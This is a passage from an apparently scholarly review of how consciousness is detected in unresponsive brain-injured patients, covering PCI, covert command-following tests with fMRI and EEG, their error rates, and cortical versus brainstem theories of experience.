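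| Unresponsive wakefulness | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

In healthy volunteers, the scores for wakefulness did not overlap with those for NREM sleep or deep anaesthesia. The place and strength of the pulse made no significant difference, and it did not matter whether people's eyes were open. The two locked-in patients scored as high as healthy people although they could move little more than their eyes, so a high score doesn't depend on being able to move.

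Among healthy people, the best test of whether PCI tracks experience or just responsiveness comes from those who are unresponsive but report experience afterwards. In 2013 the evidence came from one such person, who scored 0.46 during REM sleep and described a dream on waking. *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* (2023) cites later findings that PCI stays high in REM sleep and under the anaesthetic ketamine, which often produces vivid dreams or hallucinations in unresponsive people.

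### The cut-off and the patients who exceed it

The Milan group that had developed PCI published a larger validation in 2016. They first tested 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been having an experience. A cut-off of 0.31 separated everyone who reported experience from everyone who reported none. A cut-off tends to work best on the people it was chosen to fit, so the results from other patients were more informative. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above 0.31.

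The group also tested 43 patients with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, divide them by score:

- 9 patients scored above 0.31.
- 21 patients responded to the pulse but scored 0.31 or less.
- 13 patients had no measurable response and scored zero.

The high scorers were also more likely to recover signs of consciousness later. Ziemann and colleagues conclude that about a fifth of patients with this diagnosis may be conscious without showing it. Patients weren't asked to do anything during the test, so a high score doesn't show covert awareness in the sense of following commands. With only 43 patients, the true share of high scorers could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

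*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) applied the same cut-off to a new sample in Moscow. Two of the researchers were based in Milan. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, as did four of the 11 unresponsive ones. This is a successful replication, but the sample is too small to show much about how common high scores are among unresponsive patients.

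Ziemann and colleagues report that PCI still detects minimally conscious patients whose ordinary EEG looks severely abnormal. A simpler version that needs fewer electrodes and much less computing detected 91.9% of them. Some evidence also suggests that the response to the pulse changes before a recovering patient's behaviour does. Most studies have tested patients weeks or months after the injury. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes using the method much earlier, on a critically ill patient whose other assessments suggested unresponsive wakefulness. According to Decentrialz's *Using Brain Measurements to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, Massachusetts General Hospital has since begun a trial with a planned 120 intensive-care patients to compare test results with outcomes six months later.

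### Whether the "unconscious" people were unconscious

PCI's perfect score on the benchmark depends on researchers having known who was having an experience. In 2013 Casali and colleagues counted anaesthetised volunteers as unconscious if they did not respond to mild prodding or shaking, which tests responsiveness. They counted sleepers as unconscious because they were in NREM sleep, even though people often dream in it. The 2016 study relied on what people said after waking, which is better, but people may still forget experiences or not report a sense of presence.

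These mistakes affect high and low scores differently. If a few of the sleepers who reported nothing were in fact dreaming, their scores of 0.31 or less mean that PCI missed their dreams, and its true sensitivity is below 100%. Its specificity would be unaffected, because nobody in the group scored high. The evidence would weaken seriously only if almost all of the "unconscious" people had been having experiences, since there would then be no clear cases of unconsciousness on which to test the index. It is hard to believe that everyone under deep anaesthesia was. Doubts about the benchmark therefore mostly concern what a low score shows.

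NREM dreams are a good place to look for experiences that these measures miss, because the dreamer's brain is producing slow waves. In one experiment, researchers gave pulses to the parietal cortex of six people over 29 nights, then woke them and asked what they had been experiencing. The pulse produced a larger slow wave, and a response that stayed locked to the pulse for less time, when the sleepers reported nothing than when they reported a dream. *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2019), which also used pulses to the parietal cortex, reports that responses below four cycles a second were less consistent from one pulse to the next before reports of experience than before reports of none. These results support the idea that down-states accompany a loss of experience even within the same stage of sleep, but they do not show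 that someone dreaming in N3 would score above 0.31.

### Awake with slow rhythms

Angelman syndrome is a rare genetic disorder that usually results from losing the mother's copy of the UBE3A gene. Children with it develop severe learning disabilities and little or no speech, and most have seizures. They also laugh a great deal, recognise people and reach for things they want, so there is no serious doubt that they have experiences.

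When these children are awake, their EEG often contains large rhythms of about two to four cycles a second across much of the scalp. Someone who saw only the recording could easily think the child was in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. In 2020 Joel Frohlich, Martin Monti and colleagues analysed recordings from 35 children with the syndrome. The children's brain activity was more complex when they were awake than when they were asleep, even though the waking recordings contained strong slow rhythms.

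Slow rhythms on the scalp therefore do not prove that someone is unconscious. The same is true of newborns, whose brain rhythms are slow because of their age. This is one reason researchers have also measured complexity in fetuses and babies.

Angelman syndrome doesn't refute the explanation based on down-states, because a scalp electrode can pick up a slow rhythm without showing whether the neurons beneath it fall silent. In these children, enough neurons may keep firing for distant areas to communicate. Frohlich's team also measured ongoing activity rather than the response to a magnetic pulse. A more decisive experiment would calculate PCI while the children are awake. If they scored below 0.31, the cut-off could not apply to everyone.

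PCI can also differ between people who are awake. Ziemann and colleagues cite a study in which people with schizophrenia had lower scores than healthy volunteers, whether they had recently become ill or had been ill for years. This does not show that they have less experience. Casali and colleagues present PCI as a graded measure of the level of consciousness, partly because lightly sedated people score between awake and deeply anaesthetised people. The schizophrenia finding is a good reason to use PCI only as evidence about whether there is any experience.

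### What can produce a low score

A patient may score low because of where researchers aim the coil. Damaged cortex may not respond to the pulse at all, even if the rest of the brain works well enough to support experience. Researchers therefore use a brain scan to avoid visible damage, test up to four places and keep the highest score. This helps, but a patient with widespread injuries may have few good places to test, and surgical drains or missing pieces of skull can rule out others. The pulse also acts mainly on the surface of the brain.

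Weak stimulation can lower the score too. Ziemann and colleagues say the first response should measure about ten microvolts, and that researchers should watch it as they adjust the coil. The patient also has to stay awake, since drowsiness alone lowers the score. Collecting about 150 responses takes several minutes. A patient may drift in and out of consciousness during that time, and the average would hide a brief period of experience.

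These problems limit what a family can conclude from a low score. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness are having experiences, and that 95% of those who are not score low. If PCI detects 95% of the patients with experience, roughly its detection rate in the minimally conscious state, a low score reduces the probability of experience from 20% to about 1%. But doctors identify minimally conscious patients by their behaviour, and patients whose injuries hide every sign of awareness may also have cortex that is harder to test. If PCI detects only 60% of the unresponsive patients with experience, the probability after a low score is still about 10%. Nobody knows the true detection rate for these patients, because there is no independent way to tell which of them are having experiences.

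Even an accurate low score would not show that the capacity for experience is absent. Casali and colleagues write that PCI can assess the capacity for consciousness, but a healthy sleeper who scores 0.2 would have experiences on waking. PCI is better understood as a sign of whether the brain is working, at the time of the test, in a way that can support experience, not of whether it could do so later.

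In some injured brains, part of the cortex seems to behave as though asleep while the patient's eyes are open. Ziemann and colleagues describe research on unresponsive patients in which the pulse briefly suppressed fast activity, above 20 cycles a second, much like the down-state in sleep. The more this suppression disrupted the effect of the pulse, the lower the patient's PCI. An injury could cause the suppression by removing input that normally keeps the cortex active. This would fit with the slow waves that also appear in cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain. If the neurons are healthy enough to recover, the patient's experience may be interrupted while the capacity for it remains largely intact. A score of zero at every site is more worrying, but it could also come from poor stimulation or from damage limited to the sites tested.

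### A test with sounds and touch

PCI requires a magnetic stimulator and specialised staff, so researchers have looked for something easier to use at the bedside. *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states* (Bertoni, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such measure in sleepers and patients. Peripersonal space is the region immediately around the body. The brain combines a touch with a sound differently depending on whether the sound comes from inside or outside this region. Bertoni and colleagues suspected that this difference requires a basic sense of having a body in a place and would therefore indicate consciousness.

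The researchers presented touches alone, near sounds alone, far sounds alone, and touches combined with near or far sounds, without requiring any response. Their index measures how much more a sound's distance affects brain rhythms of 20–30 cycles a second when a touch accompanies the sound. It is the difference in the strength of these rhythms between near and far sounds alone, minus the same difference for sounds with touch, measured in the second after the stimulus. The index was positive in 13 of 15 healthy volunteers when they were awake.

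The volunteers then slept in the laboratory, where researchers woke them about nine times a night. Thirteen people provided usable sleep data. In NREM sleep, the index was about as high before reports of a dream as in waking, and significantly lower before reports of no experience. It did not differ significantly between dreams that people could describe and white dreams, which makes it less likely that the index reflects only the ability to remember. The sounds and touches rarely entered the dreams, so the index seems to reflect the state of the brain and not whether the sleeper perceived the stimuli.

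The difference between dreaming and dreamless sleep is encouraging but only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.026). The researchers could not test it in REM sleep because nobody woken from that stage reported having no experience. They also combined N2 with N3. Sleepers reported no experience after 50% of awakenings from N3 and 22% from N2, so the index may partly reflect how deeply people slept.

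The researchers used only 16 electrodes to record the 72 patients, who were in an acute rehabilitation unit, on average about a month after their injuries. Patients with a higher index tended to score better on the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, the standard bedside test of awareness, though the correlation was modest (0.35). The index correlated somewhat better with their recovery when they left the unit about three weeks later (0.43). It still helped predict recovery even after the researchers allowed for the bedside score, but the correlation fell to 0.25.

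Bertoni and colleagues also chose a threshold above which they predicted a good outcome. Six of the seven patients above it did well, but so did 13 patients below it. The researchers chose the threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so it would probably perform worse on new ones.

A correlation with recovery is also weak evidence about experience, since a healthier brain may both recover better and process sounds and touches better. Most of these patients were not difficult tests of whether someone is conscious, because clinicians using a more detailed examination than the standard scale had already found small spontaneous movements in 67 of the 72 that they took as signs of intention. The case for the index as a marker of experience therefore depends mainly on the 13 sleepers. It would be much stronger if the index could identify patients whom doctors had judged completely unresponsive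 but who were later shown, by independent means, to have been aware.

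## Covert awareness in unresponsive patients

Doctors usually test whether an injured person is aware by asking them to do something. If a patient lifts a finger when a doctor asks, she must have heard and understood. If she doesn't, she may be unaware, or aware but unable to move the finger. Since 2006 researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by recording patients' brain activity while giving them instructions.

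### The bedside examination

The standard examination is the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. The examiner tests the patient's responses to stimuli such as sounds, commands, a moving mirror and pressure on a fingernail, then scores them in six parts. The total ranges from 0 to 23, but the diagnosis depends on particular responses, not the total. Any one of the responses in the last column is enough for a diagnosis of the minimally conscious state.

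| Part | Highest score | Least response that counts as a sign of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 4 | Follows a command in three of four trials |
| Sight | 5 | Fixes the eyes on an object |
| Movement | 6 | Moves a hand to the place that hurts |
| Mouth and speech | 3 | Says an intelligible word |
| Communication | 2 | Tries to answer yes-or-no questions, even if unreliably |
| Wakefulness | 3 | None |

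Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, used the scale to check the diagnoses of 103 patients in Belgium. Hospital staff had agreed that 44 of them were vegetative. A researcher then examined each patient once and found signs of awareness in 18 of the 44 (41%). Two studies in the 1990s had found error rates between 37% and 43%. Staff made more mistakes with patients who had been injured long ago (14 of 29) than with recent cases (4 of 15), perhaps because they had not used any standard scale on about half of the long-term patients.

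The researchers knew the staff's diagnosis before each examination, so they may have been too ready to disagree with it. Eight of the 18 patients showed no sign of awareness beyond fixing their eyes on something or following it, which Bayne, Hohwy and Owen considered the least certain sign. If we leave those eight out, staff still missed signs of awareness in 10 of the 44 patients, or 23%. A single examination can also miss signs because patients can fluctuate between states over minutes, hours or days, as Hudson, Seagreaves and Maiga (2026) note in *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury*.

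These error rates do not apply to coma, because Schnakers and colleagues included only patients who opened their eyes part of the time. In intensive care, doctors have traditionally used "coma" for anyone who scores 8 or less out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. Hudson and colleagues call this an oversimplification, since patients in that range may be in a coma, a state of unresponsive wakefulness or a minimally conscious state. They recommend a shortened version of the Coma Recovery Scale for use in intensive care.

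Doctors sometimes use the word "coma" loosely, as one study shows. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, researchers filmed 37 patients with Glasgow Coma Scale scores of 8 or less while a recording told them to open their eyes or make other facial movements. Software that measured movements too small for clinicians to notice found that 30 patients opened their eyes to command, compared with 25 seen by clinicians, and it detected the movement about four days earlier on average. A patient who reliably opens her eyes when asked is not in a coma in the strict sense. Her awareness isn't covert either, since close observation of her behaviour reveals it.

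### Commands that need no movement

In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who was still in unresponsive wakefulness five months after a severe head injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home, for about 30 seconds at a time with rest after each period. When she was asked to imagine tennis, activity rose in an area that helps to plan movement. When she was asked to imagine her home, it rose in areas that people use to picture places and find their way around them. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

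The researchers then tested 54 patients with the same tasks and published the results in 2010. Five could do them, two diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness and three with the minimally conscious state. The researchers asked one of the five yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father had a particular name. They told him to imagine tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". According to *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, he answered five of the six questions correctly. The scan for the other question showed almost no activity in the relevant areas, so he gave no answer rather than a wrong one. Someone guessing would get all five right only about once in 32 attempts.

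### How many patients respond

Patients in intensive care are hard to scan because they must leave the ward and lie still in the machine. Jan Claassen, a neurologist at Columbia University in New York, used EEG instead. His team recorded 104 patients with recent brain injuries who did not respond to spoken commands. During the recording, a voice repeatedly told them to keep opening and closing a hand and then to stop. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, a machine-learning program looked for brain activity specific to each patient that showed they had understood. *Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following* reports that the program found such activity in 16 of the 104 patients (15%). Some of the 104 could follow an object with their eyes or reach towards a painful place, so not all were in a coma or in unresponsive wakefulness.

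Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results from 353 adults at six centres in North America and Europe. In a typical test, a patient heard "imagine opening and closing your hand", then an instruction to stop 15 to 30 seconds later, repeated for several minutes (Mass General Brigham, *International Study Detects Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*). Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 responded on fMRI, EEG or both. Of the other 112, who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 responded on these tests.

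| Tests the patient had | No visible command-following | Visible command-following or speech |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

The 25% is a share of all 241 patients, though it is sometimes quoted as the share of patients in a coma who are secretly aware. Of the 241, 101 were minimally conscious, so they had already shown some sign of awareness. Among the other 140, who had a diagnosis of coma or unresponsive wakefulness, 28 (20%) responded. Bodien and colleagues didn't separate the two diagnoses. But 70% of the 241 patients were tested at least four weeks after their injury, when a coma has nearly always ended, so the result is mainly about unresponsive wakefulness.

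About 36% of the patients with head injuries responded, compared with 9% of those whose brains had been deprived of oxygen, usually by a cardiac arrest. A lack of oxygen tends to damage the cortex widely, while a blow to the head may leave much of it working but cut its connections to the muscles.

### What the tests may miss

Examiners had watched the 112 patients in the right-hand column follow commands, so nearly all of them could do so, yet the tests missed 62%. The tests therefore probably also miss many patients who can follow commands but cannot show it.

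Suppose that the tests detect 38% of patients who can follow commands, whether or not those patients can move, and wrongly identify 5% of patients who cannot. If *x* is the share of the unresponsive group who can follow commands, then

0.38*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.25

so *x* = 0.20 / 0.33, or about 61%. On these assumptions, the tests would have found fewer than half of the patients who could follow commands.

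The result depends heavily on the 5%, which is only an assumption.

| Assumed rate of false positives | Share able to follow commands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 28% |

The estimate also depends on the tests detecting the same share of aware patients in both groups. They might do better with patients who cannot move, because someone whose only problem is that signals do not reach her muscles may concentrate more easily than someone who can squeeze a hand on a good day but soon loses focus. If the tests detected 60% of aware patients who cannot move, the estimate would be 36%. If the unresponsive patients had worse injuries and the tests detected only 25% of those who were aware, it would be 100%.

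The patients were not a representative sample either. Many took part because relatives had heard of the research and contacted the team, and these relatives may be more likely to have noticed signs of awareness. Each centre used its own tasks and analysis, and the share of patients with covert responses ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The same calculation for each type of test, still assuming 5% false positives, gives 50% for patients who had only fMRI, 47% for those who had only EEG and 76% for those who had both. The 61% therefore illustrates how far a positive rate can fall below the true rate, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many unresponsive patients can follow commands.

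### What to call it

Researchers have used 25 different names for covert awareness in unresponsive patients. To settle on one, Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues surveyed 96 specialists for *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025), and 75 completed both rounds. In the final round, 87% agreed with the term "covert awareness". Agreement with "cognitive motor dissociation" was 73%, below the threshold for consensus.

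The agreed definition of covert awareness, also called cognitive motor dissociation, covers patients with a disorder of consciousness who do not communicate by speech or gesture but may be able to follow commands or communicate by changing their brain activity. This is broader than the definition in most studies. A woman who squeezes a hand when asked but cannot answer questions could meet it, but Bodien and colleagues would not have counted her, because she follows commands visibly. The term "cognitive motor dissociation" describes a gap between what patients can think and what they can do, while "covert awareness" also implies that they have conscious experience.

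### From command-following to experience

Nobody observes a patient's awareness in these tests. Researchers observe a difference between recordings, and infer experience by an argument with three premises:

1. The patient's brain activity really did change with the instructions.
2. It changed because she was doing what she was told.
3. She could not have done that without having experience.
4. So she was having experience during the test.

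A dispute over EEG concerned the first premise. In 2011 Damian Cruse, Owen and their colleagues asked patients in unresponsive wakefulness to imagine moving either a hand or their toes. For three of 16 patients, a computer could tell from the EEG which instruction they had heard. *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG* gives its accuracy as 61–78%, where guessing would be right half the time. A team led by Andrew Goldfine objected that Cruse's team had treated the EEG recordings as independent of each other. The instructions came in blocks, with the same one repeated many times, and EEG drifts over minutes as a patient grows drowsy or the contact between skin and electrode changes. Recordings from the same block therefore resemble each other even if the patient is doing nothing, so treating them as independent made the evidence look stronger than it was. When Goldfine's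 team reanalysed the data without this assumption, the patients' results were no longer significant.

Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012, *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*) then used a simpler method and only four electrodes to test a man who had repeatedly been diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years. They asked him to try to move his left or right hand, with rests in between, and again found that his brain activity changed with the commands.

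Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, tested ten published methods for false positives by running them on patients who had received no commands. They took ordinary hospital EEGs from 974 patients, pretended that commands had occurred at set times, and counted how often each method falsely detected command-following. They then repeated the test on 730 new patients.

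Seven of the ten methods gave false positives in no more than about 7% of patients. Claassen's 2019 method gave 6.9% in the first group and 3.4% in the second. Cruse's 2011 method gave about 2%, so it is hard to attribute its three positives among 16 patients to false alarms alone. But where a publication was vague about a step, Gorenshtein and colleagues chose the version that gave the fewest positives, so the true rate may be higher. The other three methods gave false positives in 14–23% of the first group. The worst was a method that Goldfine's own group had published in 2011. Gorenshtein and colleagues traced its errors to the similar mistake of treating measurements from within one command as independent. A corrected version gave false positives in 0.8% of new patients.

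Given these figures, false positives may have been more common than the 5% assumed above at some centres, since Bodien and colleagues cite Goldfine's method among those that their centres had tested on healthy volunteers. The figures are uncertain, because Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the methods from published descriptions, and a second attempt to rebuild two of them gave quite different results.

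The second premise fails if the words themselves cause the change in brain activity. Critics suggested soon after Owen's first paper that hearing "tennis" might activate areas involved in movement, whether or not the listener imagines anything. His team replied that the woman's response lasted the full 30 seconds until she was told to rest, and that sentences which merely mention tennis do not cause such a lasting response in healthy people. The yes-or-no answers are even harder to explain this way. The researchers had told the man in advance what to imagine for each answer, and the questions mentioned neither tennis nor his house, yet his brain activity depended on the correct answer.

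A cortical response to speech does not by itself show that a patient is aware. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who covertly follow commands from those whose cortex responds to speech but who show no sign of following instructions. Patients in the second group may still be having experiences, but command-following provides no evidence of this in their case.

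In tests that compare "keep moving your hand" with "stop", a command may also produce a positive result by rousing a drowsy patient for a few seconds, or making her more attentive, without her attempting the movement. When Gorenshtein and colleagues analysed recordings from stroke patients, Goldfine's method readily distinguished imagining a movement from resting, but could rarely tell whether the imagined movement was of the left or right hand. A positive result may therefore show that the patient was engaged with the task, but not that she was imagining moving a hand. That would still be evidence of experience, though weaker than an answer to a question.

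The third premise is partly philosophical. To pass the test, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and repeatedly keep at the task for several seconds. Someone who accepts a hand squeeze as evidence of experience can hardly reject this evidence on principle, since nobody thinks that moving the fingers is what makes a person aware.

The strongest counterexample comes from an experiment by Kouider and colleagues, in which sleepers' brains prepared to respond with the correct hand to each word, perhaps without awareness. But the sleepers were continuing a task they already knew, whereas Owen's patient was given a new one months after her injury and kept up each response for half a minute. The only comparable thing sleepers have done is answer questions during lucid dreams, when they are having experiences.

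Theories of consciousness differ in how directly they support the third premise. Global workspace theory supports it, because a patient who remembers an instruction and uses it to guide a task must have made it widely available in her brain. Supporters of integrated information theory would treat command-following as only indirect evidence, because what a system does doesn't settle its causal structure. The philosopher Colin Klein accepts that patients who respond are probably conscious but doubts that they are acting on their own intentions. He compares them to people with akinetic mutism, who are awake but hardly move or speak, seemingly because they cannot form or maintain an intention to act. If he is right, a patient who can imagine playing tennis when prompted may still be unable to make decisions about her treatment.

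If all three premises hold, the patient was having experience during the test. The test also shows that she can understand language, which a high PCI score does not show. It doesn't show how much of the day she is aware or what she feels.

### When a patient does not respond

A failed test is weak evidence against experience. The clearest reason is that 62% of patients who visibly followed commands also failed. Even in healthy volunteers, the centres in Bodien's study detected responses in only 70–100% of people, depending on the method.

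In the imaginary group above, 61% of patients can follow commands, and the tests detect 38% of those who can. A patient from this group who tests negative still has about a 50% chance of being able to follow commands. Her chance of having experience is higher, since experience doesn't require that ability.

More demanding tests can fail with people who are certainly aware. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes a system that plays the words "yes" and "no" in an irregular order and uses EEG to detect which one the listener is attending to. It worked for 17 of 18 healthy people, but none of the three patients with locked-in syndrome from a brainstem injury could control it.

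In Bodien's study, fMRI and EEG agreed little more often than they would have by chance (kappa was 0.02–0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the positive results may have been false, but two tests with few false positives would also agree poorly if each missed most of the patients who could follow commands. For example, if 60% of patients could follow commands, and each test independently detected a quarter of them and wrongly identified 5% of the rest, kappa would be about 0.07. The poor agreement therefore means that neither test can confirm the other in a single patient, but it does not prove that either is worthless.

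### Controlling a tone

The man who answered questions by imagining tennis had to be in an fMRI scanner for every answer. In October 2026, Claassen's team published a study in the journal *Brain* of a system that uses ordinary EEG electrodes at the bedside. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), patients hear a series of beeps through headphones, and a recorded voice asks them to change how fast the beeps come by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analyses the EEG as it arrives and adjusts their speed. The voice encourages patients when the beeps change and congratulates them when they reach the target.

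Lenz (2026) reports in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* that 13 of 41 unresponsive patients, tested within days of a severe brain injury, could control the beeps after a short period of training. The 13 included every patient whom a separate examination had found to be covertly following commands. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, though both tests relied on EEG and hand movements and so could share some errors. Because the study was small and took place in a single hospital, the true share among similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%.

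The headlines described these patients as comatose or apparently comatose. "Unresponsive" is more accurate, because a person who can speed up a tone when asked is responding purposefully and so is not strictly in a coma, even if her eyes never open.

Lenz reports that patients who could control the beeps later recovered consciousness and independence much more often than the others. Claassen's team had found a similar link in 2019. A year after their injuries, 7 of the 16 patients with covert responses (44%) could manage without help for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of the 84 patients without them (14%). Inside Precision Medicine describes later work by the same group, in which covert command-following was a better predictor of an earlier good recovery than the patient's age or the severity or cause of the injury. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain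 Activity in Intensive Care*, a smaller study, used light to track blood oxygen in the cortex and found responses in 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. These patients were more likely than the others to follow commands within a week, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The link with recovery is evidence that the tests detect something real, because purely random false positives would not predict who gets better. As with other markers, it is weaker evidence that the patients were aware when tested, because a healthier brain may also produce the fluctuating EEG that some methods mistake for command-following. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that Goldfine's original method gave more false positives on artificial EEG when the signal's strength fluctuated more.

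Families mainly hope the beeps will lead to conversation, which the system does not yet allow. Relatives and patients suggested adding a familiar voice and ways to report pain or hunger. A patient changes the speed of a beep by repeating one kind of effort with constant feedback. Answering questions would be harder, because she would have to choose between two signals and produce the right one reliably, on a day when she may be awake and attentive for only a few minutes.

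## Which parts of the brain experience needs, and when they form

Almost every brain test on unresponsive patients measures activity in the cortex, whether doctors use magnetic pulses or ask the patient to imagine playing tennis. These tests can help rule out experience only if experience depends on the cortex. A minority of neuroscientists think the most basic form of experience, feeling good or bad, arises in the brainstem, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. If they are right, some patients with little working cortex may still feel pain or comfort. A fetus might also begin to feel earlier than if feeling required the cortex, because the brainstem matures first.

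### The cortical view

Most researchers think that experience requires the cortex and the *thalamocortical connections* that link it in both directions with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The best evidence is that damage to a particular part of the cortex removes a particular kind of experience. People who lose an area that deals with colour may see the world in greys. People who lose the primary visual cortex on one side say they see nothing in the opposite half of their field of view, yet some can point to a light there when asked to guess, an ability called blindsight. The upper brainstem still receives signals from the eyes in these patients and probably helps to guide the guesses, so it seems able to use visual information without producing visual experience.

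Supporters of this view disagree about which parts of the cortex matter. Siclari's dream experiments suggest that the back does, and *Are Infants Conscious?* (Passos-Ferreira, 2023) cites evidence that most damage to the front does not affect consciousness directly. The dispute matters for babies because their sensory areas mature before their frontal areas. The density of connections between neurons peaks about three months after birth in sensory areas, but only at about 15 months in the frontal areas that support planning and reasoning.

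Researchers agree that experience needs the brainstem, since a small injury to its upper part can cause a coma. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, most researchers regard activity there as an "enabling condition" for experience, meaning that experience depends on it but isn't produced by it. The heart is another enabling condition, since people lose consciousness within seconds when it stops.

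### The brainstem view

Supporters of the brainstem view give the upper brainstem a larger role in experience. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun reported that stimulating the ascending reticular activating system in cats produced wake-like rhythms in the cortex. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurologist Herbert Jasper then studied patients who had lost large areas of cortex to surgery, in some cases a whole hemisphere. According to *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, they concluded that the patients remained conscious and had lost only "certain forms of information".

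The Swedish neuroscientist Björn Merker gave the view its best-known modern form in "Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex" (2007). An animal that moves around must keep matching its needs to what its surroundings offer. According to Closer To Truth's *Merker’s Midbrain-Centered Reality Space*, Merker thinks the upper brainstem does this by combining perception, motivation and action in a single model of the world centred on the animal's body. He holds that this is enough for basic experience, and that the cortex makes the contents of experience richer.

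Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, attribute experience to two brain systems. The activating system keeps the brain awake, and the *periaqueductal grey*, a column of cells in the midbrain, makes being awake feel pleasant or unpleasant. They cite experiments on several mammals, and a few human cases, in which extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey abolished nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness. This evidence is limited because an animal that could no longer express its feelings would look the same as one that no longer had any.

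Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, points out in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007) that painful stimuli activate areas of the cortex, but stimulating those areas with electricity does not cause pain. Widespread seizures don't cause pain either, and people with cortical damage still feel it. By contrast, stimulating the visual cortex makes people see flashes of light. In *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022), Devor and Mark Baron of Harvard Medical School conclude that the experience of pain arises below the cortex. *Searching in the wrong place*, from the same year, extends the idea to other experiences and suggests that the cortex sends processed information to a "consciousness generator", perhaps in the brainstem. In *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025), Baron, Minert and Devor propose that pain was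 the first experience to evolve. They argue that the message to fight or flee needs little processing, and that the cortex later began to supply more complex information to circuits that were already conscious.

The argument from pain has exceptions, since stimulating the insula, a region of the cortex, sometimes causes pain, and a few people have painful seizures. Baron and Devor also argue, in *From molecule to oblivion*, that a common class of anaesthetics removes consciousness by acting on a small group of brainstem neurons. Even if they are right, this fits both views, because those neurons may keep the rest of the brain awake, in which case silencing them would remove experience wherever it arises.

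The two views differ most over patients whose cortex has been largely destroyed, for example by cardiac arrest, but who open their eyes and breathe without help. On the cortical view, such a patient feels nothing when she grimaces, but on the brainstem view she may be in distress that neither PCI nor a test of covert command-following could detect.

### Cortex cut off from the world

Cortex without a brainstem would help test whether cortical activity is enough for experience. In "Are There Islands of Awareness?" (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether brain tissue could have experiences with no input from the senses or the body and no way of affecting behaviour. Dreams show that experience can continue with little input or behaviour. If the right kind of cortical activity is enough, cutting the remaining connections might not end experience. The three researchers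 suggested studying brains kept alive outside the body, clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory, and people who have had a hemispherotomy.

Surgeons perform a hemispherotomy on patients, mostly children, whose severe epilepsy starts in one hemisphere and does not respond to drugs. They disconnect the diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave much of it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious with the other hemisphere, which shows that half a cortex is enough for experience. The isolated half has no connection to the parts of the brain that control speech, so the patient can't tell anyone whether that half is having experiences.

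*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025) reports EEG recordings from ten awake children before and after this operation. Afterwards, the isolated cortex produced strong slow waves of fewer than two cycles a second. Its spectral exponent, which measures how steeply the strength of brain rhythms falls as their frequency rises, reached values typical of deep anaesthesia and unresponsive wakefulness. When compared with recordings from other children, activity in the connected hemisphere resembled wakefulness, while activity in the isolated one resembled deep NREM sleep.

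This makes experience in the isolated cortex less likely but does not exclude it, because adults woken from deep sleep (N3) describe an experience about half the time, and children with Angelman syndrome have strong slow rhythms while wide awake. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that the isolated side keeps some activity in a network of areas that are active together when people rest and let their minds wander. That is weak evidence of experience, because organised resting activity also appears in lightly sedated preterm babies (Lagercrantz and Changeux, *The Emergence of Human Consciousness*, 2009).

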